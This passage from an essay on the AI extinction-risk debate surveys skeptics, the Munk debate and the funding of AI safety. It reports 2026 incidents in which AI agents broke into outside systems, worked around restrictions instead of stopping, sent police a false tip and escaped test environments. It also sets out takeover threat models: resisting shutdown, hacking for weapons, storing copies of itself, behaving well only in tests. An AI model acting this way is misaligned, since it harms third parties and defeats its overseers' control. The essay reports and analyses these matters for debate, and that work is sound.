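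*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, covers research on both halves of this argument. Anthropomorphism is the habit of treating nonhuman things as if they were human. On trust, the review describes an experiment by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, who found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. People who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to do so. This only partly supports the worry about trust, since seeming competent appears to matter more than seeming to have an inner life, and it doesn't show that the beliefs caused the trust.

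The review cites a finding by Petersen and Almor that people divide responsibility between an AI system and its creators differently depending on whether the system is described as an agent or an instrument. Most of its other points about blame are philosophical arguments. For example, if a self-driving car hits someone, talk of the car's poor judgement can hide the decisions of the developers and the operator. Even the phrase "algorithmic bias", which critics of AI use themselves, can obscure the people who chose the data. The review also points out that people who demand that a "rogue" chatbot be punished by deletion overlook the humans in charge.

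But companies can also gain from making AI seem harmless. The review uses Scorici and colleagues' term "humanwashing" for giving a product a friendly human face that makes it seem so. If a human manner helps to sell software, a company has more reason to present its chatbot as a helpful colleague than as a future threat.

People can call a machine an agent without excusing anybody. The review proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, while people remain responsible for designing and using it. Ordinary speech already works this way. When a neighbour says that the dog bit the postman, everyone understands that the owner will have to pay. The owner might even be more to blame for having known that the dog was hard to control. Similarly, a company that has warned that its product may escape control would find it difficult to claim later that it didn't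 know of the risk.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested this criticism. AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, took actions nobody had asked for on outsiders' systems. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data. In October Anthropic reported that during tests and internal use, Claude had taken unwanted actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In one case a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

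Anthropic titled its account *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and explained that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Gebru and Bender could fairly object to this description, because it is equally accurate to say that Anthropic connected a model to the live internet without adequate restrictions. But although Anthropic called the impact minimal, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That only makes sense if the access had been its own responsibility.

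Officials directed their complaints at the companies. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not learn of the June break-in until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Philadelphia's police also called the two months it had taken to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable". CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents and safeguards. The commission later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives.

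So far, talk of machines that act on their own has not led governments to blame the machines. It could still matter in court, since some hacking laws apply only to people who intended to break in, and a company whose agent broke in unprompted can argue that no one intended to. In Europe, the companies may have a different defence. Reuters reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies after they disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the companies would escape penalties because of how lawmakers wrote the exemption, regardless of what anyone believed about digital minds.

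## Researchers who doubt the technical case for extinction risk

The AI agents that got into other people's systems in 2026 did little damage, and their makers could still switch them off. People who fear extinction worry that a far more capable system might one day do something similar when nobody can switch it off. Some AI researchers think this is very unlikely or impossible because of how AI systems work, not because of what companies gain from the warnings.

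Swoboda and colleagues lay out the case for existential risk in steps. People find it hard to say exactly what they want. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. For the reasons Bostrom gave, a machine with a badly stated goal may also try to stay switched on, gather resources and stop anyone from changing the goal. If it can improve its own design, it may plan, hack and persuade far better than its owners can by the time they try to correct it. Some skeptics doubt that machines will become so capable, while others accept that they will but doubt that people would lose control of them.

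### Form and meaning

Emily Bender doubts that language models understand anything. She and Alexander Koller argue that a word's meaning depends on its connection to something outside the text, such as the object it names or the speaker's purpose. Because training text contains only words in a certain order, they conclude that a program that learns only from text can't learn meaning, however much text it is trained on. This argument underlies their octopus thought experiment and the phrase "stochastic parrot". If the argument is right, a model that writes "I want to stay switched on" has no more wish to survive than a book containing the same sentence.

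Companies now train the leading models on images as well as text. They also run the code the models write and let the models learn from whether it worked. Bender could answer that an image file is only more form, but that answer would not cover a program crashing, which is an event outside the text.

Text also carries more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. The octopus had seen only the messages of two islanders. A model that has read thousands of accounts of bear attacks can give sensible advice about bears without having met one, as can most people who live in cities. Even if the advice means nothing to the model, the argument is then no longer a guide to what the model will fail to do, and the fear of extinction is about what machines do. A program that finds and exploits a flaw in a power company's software can cause a blackout whether or not it understands what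 it is doing. Bender's argument remains a good reason not to infer feelings or intentions from fluent sentences.

### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models concerns the way they write. A model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Suppose that each token goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and that one wrong token spoils the answer. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

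(1 − e)^n.

If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004 per cent of the time. Better training doesn't help much, because halving the error rate only doubles the length at which accuracy falls to 37 per cent.

The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions fit real models badly. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that errors are independent. They argue that errors cluster, because a model that gets one important fact wrong goes on to write a fluent passage that agrees with the mistake. Clustering leaves more answers free of errors. At an error rate of 0.01 per token, 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each contain about 1,000 errors. If the errors come in groups of ten, with each group in a different answer, they spoil only 100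 answers, and the other 90 per cent are right.

Tokens also differ in difficulty. After "the United States of", almost any model will write "America". Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If k of the n tokens are key tokens of this kind, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

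where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens with 90 key ones, an error rate of 1 per cent on those and none on the others. It is right about 40 per cent of the time instead of 0.004 per cent. But if key tokens stay at 9 per cent of the text, an answer of 10,000 tokens is right only about 0.01 per cent of the time, so LeCun's problem returns at greater length. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by supposing that key tokens increase more slowly than the text does, since even a whole book depends on a limited number of decisions. They admit that nobody has yet measured all these quantities together.

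A wrong token doesn't necessarily spoil an answer, either. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formalizes the argument that it does, but assumes that each question has a single correct response. That assumption fits some arithmetic problems, but a request for a letter has many good responses.

LeCun's formula also leaves out self-correction. This was a fair description of many models in 2023, when *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) listed the inability to change text already written as one of their basic limits. In one of its test puzzles, a shopper pays $2.50 for a pencil and a pen, and the pencil is $2 dearer. The model must give the price of the pen before explaining its reasoning. The correct answer is 25 cents, but a model that writes 50 cents can't delete it and may use the explanation to defend it.

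Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, so a model can first guess 50 cents, then check that guess and abandon it. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct repair, which lets a model go back and choose an earlier token again based on the tokens that follow it. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), models reliably fix an error presented as someone else's but miss the same error in their own output, though inserting the word "Wait" removes 89.3 per cent of this blind spot. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal treatment of compounding errors, still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake.

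A user can also ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues report that this raised one model's score on a test of school mathematics by 17.9 points without new training. The method works when the model's mistakes vary between attempts, but not when the model repeats the same mistake because it lacks a fact.

A long mathematical proof is about the hardest test of LeCun's argument, because one false step can invalidate it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson described the results that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs have versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step. Models whose errors accumulated as the formula predicts could hardly have produced them.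 The proofs are less relevant to Bender's argument, since Lean also works entirely with form.

LeCun used his error argument to claim that language models were the wrong design. He expected other designs to outsmart people eventually, so the argument was not a reason to think AI safe. Its failure suggests that very capable machines may arrive sooner than he thought, but does not show whether people will be able to control them.

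### Whether a clever machine would want power

LeCun has separate reasons for thinking that people will stay in control. He said in Paris in June 2023 that the idea that AI will take over the world is "a projection of human nature on machines", as Taylor reported. People often want to dominate one another, but LeCun doesn't think intelligence causes this desire, so engineers could build a very intelligent machine that would serve people without trying to dominate them.

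LeCun's argument is a better answer to films about power-hungry machines than to Bostrom, whose argument doesn't require a machine to enjoy power. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to keep patients' records available at all times. The system can't do that while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if it has no ambition. LeCun could reply that engineers would also build in a willingness to be switched off. They might, but nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably for a machine much cleverer than its makers.

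Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the paperclip story contradicts itself, because a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would surely understand that nobody wanted the Earth turned into paperclips. She told El País in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values.

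The usual reply is that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A swindler knows that the victim wants to keep the money and takes it anyway. The general claim, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The thesis is probably true, but it shows only that a highly intelligent machine with a harmful goal is possible. How likely such a machine is depends on how people train it. Mitchell could still be right if learning from human writing and approval nearly always produces a machine that shares our values, but so far neither side can show whether it does.

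Andrew Ng listed biased and inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power among the real risks of AI in *Existential Risk?*, a letter he wrote a week after the extinction statement, but he couldn't see how these would lead to extinction. He cited AI researcher Chris Manning's view that a large, quiet majority of the field was building useful software and thought the risks manageable. Ng thought the fear of AI was similar to earlier fears of new technology. People once feared that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies, and they called the car "the devil wagon". He admitted, though, that the fear of AI was more intense and that prominent scientists shared it.

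His examples come from a website that collects fears that turned out to be silly. Someone could just as easily collect early warnings that turned out to be right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol, so his examples show only that people sometimes worry too much. Ng more usefully asked for a concrete account of how AI could cause extinction, and Bengio tried to give one in a chain of probabilities published the same month.

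### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, a Canadian debate series held a public debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark supported the motion, and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it. Before they spoke, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion and 33 per cent disagreed, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds.

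von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, sets out what each speaker argued, while admitting to a heavy bias in favour of the motion. Bengio said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind about how soon superhuman AI might arrive. Tegmark put the risk above 10 per cent and warned against simply assuming that superhuman AI would be impossible or safe. LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. LeCun also thought that people with good intentions would have better AI than people with bad ones. Mitchell called the motion science fiction, said that AI had no will of its own, and complained that such talk drew attention away from actual harms.

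LeCun and Mitchell were skeptical for incompatible reasons. LeCun expected machines to become smarter than people and trusted engineers to keep them docile, whereas Mitchell thought machines would remain below human level for a long time. Someone who finds each argument partly convincing can't simply add the two together, because if machines do surpass people, Mitchell's main reason for calm no longer applies and safety depends on engineers keeping the machines docile, as LeCun expected.

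The voting system broke down, so the organisers asked the audience to vote by email and later published a result of 64 to 36. Munk Debates (2023) put the change at 3 per cent of the audience, but the debate's own page listed a 4-point gain for the skeptics. Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall in support from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent would be 3.8 points, while the rounded figures, 67 and 64, are only 3 apart. By either count the skeptics won under the debate's rules, although almost two-thirds of those voting still agreed with the motion. The people who voted by email may also have differed from the audience in the hall.

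### Human frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two other arguments that often appear in newspapers and interviews. According to the argument from human frailty, AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as careless design, malicious use or lazy regulation. In one study they cite, an AI system for designing medicines easily generated thousands of possible chemical weapons because researchers asked it to. Proponents conclude that since we should try to reduce recklessness and malice anyway, there is little need to spend much on studying the risk of machines taking over.

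Swoboda and colleagues accept that much of the danger from AI comes from human failings, but they deny that this makes studying takeovers unnecessary. A regulator may need to study how a takeover could happen to know which careless acts matter most. They also warn that "frailty" can be defined so broadly that it explains every technological disaster, in which case the argument tells us only to avoid mistakes. For example, several research groups might each behave responsibly but produce results that are dangerous in combination, and one could call their failure to coordinate a human frailty. They also doubt that people can overcome their weaknesses well enough, since Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

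According to the checkpoints argument, humanity would have many chances to prevent extinction by AI. Before a machine could kill everyone, people would have to build it, give it control of resources and access to terrible weapons, automate the economy it depends on and then fail to turn it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Richards and colleagues, in the Noema essay, argue that a superintelligence would need people to make its chips and generate its electricity, so it would want to preserve us much as we want to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen.

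Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail. A superintelligence could make money on the financial markets, hack its way to weapons and store copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. Their reply depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually every domain. We would expect such an intellect to defeat us, but the definition doesn't show that anyone will build one. A machine that is better than us at only some things might still need our power stations.

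They are more hopeful about stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence, if people can recognise a dangerous system in time and agree not to make it. Neither condition is certain to be met. Models have shown new abilities that their own developers did not expect, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

The incidents of 2026 provide a partial answer to Schmidt's question. People did notice, but the Australian government and the Philadelphia police didn't learn what the agents had done until months later. The delay did little harm because the agents weren't trying to spread or hide, but a delay like that could be far too long if an agent were.

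### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they expect people to remain in charge. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society much as electricity did, over decades and through the choices of people and institutions.

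Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because a better model has little effect until somebody turns it into a product and others reorganise their work around it. Factories had electricity for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Driverless cars took more than twenty years to develop, since a car can't learn from millions of crashes on real streets. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust test scores as a guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but little of a lawyer's work resembles answering exam questions.

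Narayanan and Kapoor discuss control in terms of "power" instead of "intelligence", and define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. Many safety researchers assume that a capable machine will become powerful, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capability from turning into power. They borrow methods from computer security and engineering, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit. For example, an AI system that pays a company's bills might have no access to the payroll and need a person's approval to send more than $10,000.

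These researchers doubt that a paperclip maximiser would gain access to anything important. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would send it straight back for repair. A more cunning system might behave well in tests and misbehave later, and the researchers concede that leading models have already shown some deception. But they consider deception an engineering problem that developers can work on like any other, partly with the help of AI.

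They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements all but ruled out a collision. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because armies may deliberately give machines power.

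They recommend that governments build resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source. This includes better defences for hospitals and power grids, duties to report accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more AI expertise in government. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power and fails completely once a single model leaks. They admit that spreading open models widely would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could be disastrous if it turns out to be uncontrollable.

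### The replies, and what the authors said next

The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. The group answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. On slow adoption, it argued that the fastest users matter more than the slowest. Hospitals may take years to approve a piece of software, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the twenty years that driverless cars needed may reflect how inefficiently those systems learned rather than a fixed limit.

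The group agreed that ordinary safeguards would control weak systems and buy time with stronger ones. But it argued that they would protect against a machine much cleverer than its guards only as well as a good password protects against a foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still check whether their staff are loyal. The group also rejected treating speculative risks as a separate class. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On one forecasting site, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. In early 2020, many people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to prepare for.

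The point about fast users is strongest when applied to the AI companies themselves. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms can't delay a company that uses its newest model to build the next one. Harm can also occur without customers, since some of Claude's unwanted actions in 2026 took place during Anthropic's own tests and internal work. But if the new model still needs factories, laboratories and permits to change the world, the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe still apply.

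Narayanan and Kapoor have since made it clearer what would change their minds. In September 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it, since it doesn't depend on any one model being weak. In November, they and the *AI 2027* team published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which the two sides still described very different futures. In a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance if AI began to improve itself. That condition is significant because the AI Futures Project expects self-improving AI within ten years. Narayanan said he takes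 the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and added, "We're not AI skeptics."

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not their account of safety. He thought AI's unforeseen dangers might justify extraordinary government powers, such as banning the release of some products. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow adoption of AI would not delay an attacker. But they argued that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so a ban would gain little time unless governments kept extending it. They proposed using those months to protect schools, hospitals and power grids, though they admitted that the American government had so far done little of this.

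Other critics of the industry dislike the word "normal" for a different reason. In a November 2026 talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education and technology writer Audrey Watters pointed out that calling AI normal is very different rhetoric from calling it snake oil, as the same two scholars had done in their earlier book (Watters, 2026). Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, say it is a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes the debate. However, an idea's origin in fiction is poor evidence against it, since novelists also imagined atomic bombs before anyone built them.

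### The forecasts and the machines of December 2026

Many skeptical claims about what AI can do have held up poorly. Mitchell's belief that AI would stay below human level for a long time no longer holds for a wide range of work, including difficult mathematics and much programming. LeCun expected language models to become obsolete soon, but the leading systems of December 2026 are still built on them.

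Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI had beaten debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It doesn't quite refute the forecast, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier experiment. Persuading a guard to unlock a door would be a better test of their forecast.

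In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) went further than most and argued that nobody had observed any of the steps that would lead to extinction, including AI that improves itself. As evidence that progress was slowing, he noted that yearly gains on a well-known test of general knowledge had dropped from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on that test cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top.

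His claim about self-improvement is harder to judge now than it was a year ago. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October completed an estimated 46 per cent of them without help, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents are contributing meaningfully to research, but staff still chose the tasks, so this is not yet a machine redesigning itself in a runaway loop.

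In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers, and a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

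None of these results settles whether people will lose control of AI. A system that can prove a famous theorem may still follow its owner's instructions more reliably than a much weaker one. Greater ability does rule out the argument that machines are too stupid to be dangerous. It also makes safeguards harder to test, because a more capable system is better at detecting tests. But LeCun's belief that AI can be made docile and Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that its access can be limited are claims about engineering, and they could be right even if AI became better than people at every intellectual task.

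### What AI researchers believe

Both sides can quote the survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent. At least half of those researchers put the chance at 5 per cent or lower, which fits Manning's description of a quiet majority that isn't alarmed. But an engineer who thought a bridge had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing would close it. A low estimate also doesn't show what a researcher would work on first. Someone might give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still start with biased medical software, because it is already hurting patients.

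With 1,580 respondents, the number in a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, random sampling error would seldom move a percentage by more than about 2.5 points. The bigger problems with such polls are that people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer, and that nobody can check the answers against experience. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from thousands of earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI catastrophes have no comparable record, and that personal guesses about them often differ by factors of ten or more. They therefore don't think governments should base policy on the numbers.

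Polls of people outside the field are even weaker technical evidence. Taylor reports that at a Yale meeting in June 2023, 42 per cent of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The 119 included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola.

Readers can also easily mistake a forecast of AI's abilities for a forecast of its danger. Von Wendt first reported that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio wrote in to correct this. The figure came from a show of hands at a workshop, where he had asked researchers, most of whom knew little about AI safety, how likely they thought superhuman AI was, but not whether it would kill anyone.

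## Who funds the two sides and who is invited to speak

Most AI researchers who answer surveys think extinction unlikely. Yet five months after the extinction statement, the British government made loss of control over AI a main subject of an international summit. Many critics say this happened because a few very rich donors paid for the institutes, think tanks and advisers who brought the idea from internet forums into government, while people who studied present harms had less money and got fewer invitations.

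### The congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised where the fellows worked. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired Altman's hearing and was now proposing to license AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security,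 and for two congressional committees helping to write AI rules. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay government staff in this way.

Open Philanthropy also had ties to companies that Congress was considering regulating. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky then sat on OpenAI's board for several years. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The 2017 grant went to a non-profit and bought no shares, so Open Philanthropy could not make money from it. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was a more ordinary conflict of interest, because he could profit from it.

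Politico's sources feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict the companies immediately. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, ran the fellowship. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked for OpenAI for a few months, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Horizon gave fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, then let them and their host offices choose their work. Some chose present harms, such as auditing AI tools for fairness. Zwetsloot also pointed out that former employees of an AI company can be among its harsher critics. Daniel Kokotajlo,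 who had worked at OpenAI, later became one of them.

Horizon may well have given no instructions, but its donor, Open Philanthropy, had a purpose. It recorded its $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellowship under pandemic preparedness and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Open Philanthropy published the grant, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert looks unfair. Horizon also depended heavily on one source. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists just under $12 million in grants to Horizon for 2023, about 99 per cent of it from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

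A donor can change what a senator hears without telling anybody what to say. If one foundation pays for ten advisers who worry about runaway AI, and nobody pays for advisers who worry about credit scoring, the senator will hear a lot about runaway AI and not much about credit scoring, even if all ten are honest and well informed.

The fellowship was a small part of Open Philanthropy's work on AI. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put its total spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million. Some of that money went through another organisation to a new think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Center for AI Safety, also a grantee, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. Not all the money came from Open Philanthropy. The entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend was paying for Americans for Responsible Innovation himself,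 and the AI Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, across all subjects and not only AI.

The network's influence is hard to measure. Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that hosted Horizon fellows, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed export controls and a coming White House action on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, made a broader claim in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of forum posts. His claim was close to what the critics had been saying, but he made it approvingly. He wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from "dozens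 of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included chip export controls, the companies' own safety policies and the draft of the EU's code of practice.

Congress is a less impressive example. Schumer and the three senators with fellows published their plan for AI policy in May 2024. It had a section on risks, but Frazier (2024) noted in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that it made headlines for its focus on innovation. The senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for research and development. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan.

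Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that the funders are too timid because they are close to the companies. In *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion among effective altruists, one participant cited the campaigner Holly Elmore, who says that many of the movement's institutions will not fund public campaigns for a pause because they might lose influence. Muehlhauser replied to similar suspicions with a collection of cases in which Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees had criticised the leading AI companies. He later admitted that it included some journalists whom Open Philanthropy had never funded, and criticising a company in public is also easier than campaigning to stop its work.

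### How the AI safety field grew

Money only partly explains how a fairly small group became so influential. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and a way of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

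Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings the student reads papers on making those models safer, posted on the same forums by other members of the community. Ahmed and colleagues argue that because people like this now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, the community's ideas will keep reaching decision-makers. The community even survived losing one of its largest donors, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed in 2022.

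Young fields usually need some way to recruit people, and nothing here is sinister. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave the AI ethics community out of their study, so it can't show whether AI safety is unusually close-knit. AI ethics has its own conferences, fellowships and favourite books. But AI safety grew up largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that this freed the field's researchers from academic baggage but may have deprived them of some of academia's strengths. Forum readers can find an error in an afternoon, whereas journal review might take a year. However, a journal's reviewer is more likely to doubt the whole project, and a community that rarely meets such people may not notice which of its assumptions are odd.

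### The TESCREAL paper

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper, arguing that the community's ideas descend from eugenics. They asked why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper with the same question.

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, for instance so that people can live indefinitely. Extropians and cosmists hope that humanity will settle space and create, or become, new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. AI safety drew many of its early supporters from the rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists.

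Jaiswal (2025) sets out the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first eugenicists, from Francis Galton onwards, tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. Twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism. In the 1990s genetic engineering raised the prospect of "improving" people within a single generation, which Gebru and Torres call second-wave eugenics. They argue that all seven movements go back to transhumanism and share many members, a mixture of utopian hope and apocalyptic fear, and a preoccupation with IQ. In their view the attempt to build AGI continues the search for a superior being, although they accept that many people who work on it hold none of these beliefs.

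*Against TESCREALISM* objects that by this reasoning anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. Judging a belief by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Galton, for example, also pioneered the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination. Gebru and Torres also have evidence unrelated to ancestry, including prejudiced remarks by prominent members. If people who design AI think some groups are less intelligent than others, there is good reason to worry about how their systems will treat those groups. But their prejudice doesn't weaken Hinton's argument that a machine might resist being switched off.

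The grouping is also loose. Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that it includes both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will lead to deaths. Brennan still finds the label helpful for outsiders, because both men assume that AI will largely decide the future and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares these shared assumptions to American Republicans' and Democrats' agreement on voting and free speech, which a medieval peasant would notice at once. The label becomes a problem when critics assume that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Torres has since said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animal welfare don't count.

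The label covers both the people who would ban advanced AI and some of those most eager to build it, so it can't explain why governments listened to one group rather than the other. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, such as how likely AI is to kill everyone in the next few decades, not about moral philosophy.

Independently of the paper's historical claims, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because testers have to know what a product is for. An engineer can list the conditions in which a car's brakes must work, but there is no such list for a chatbot that gives medical advice, writes software and comforts the lonely. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a clear, limited purpose. They also say companies that describe AGI as a safety problem can call themselves guardians of humanity while selling unsafe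 products.

### The Bletchley Park summit

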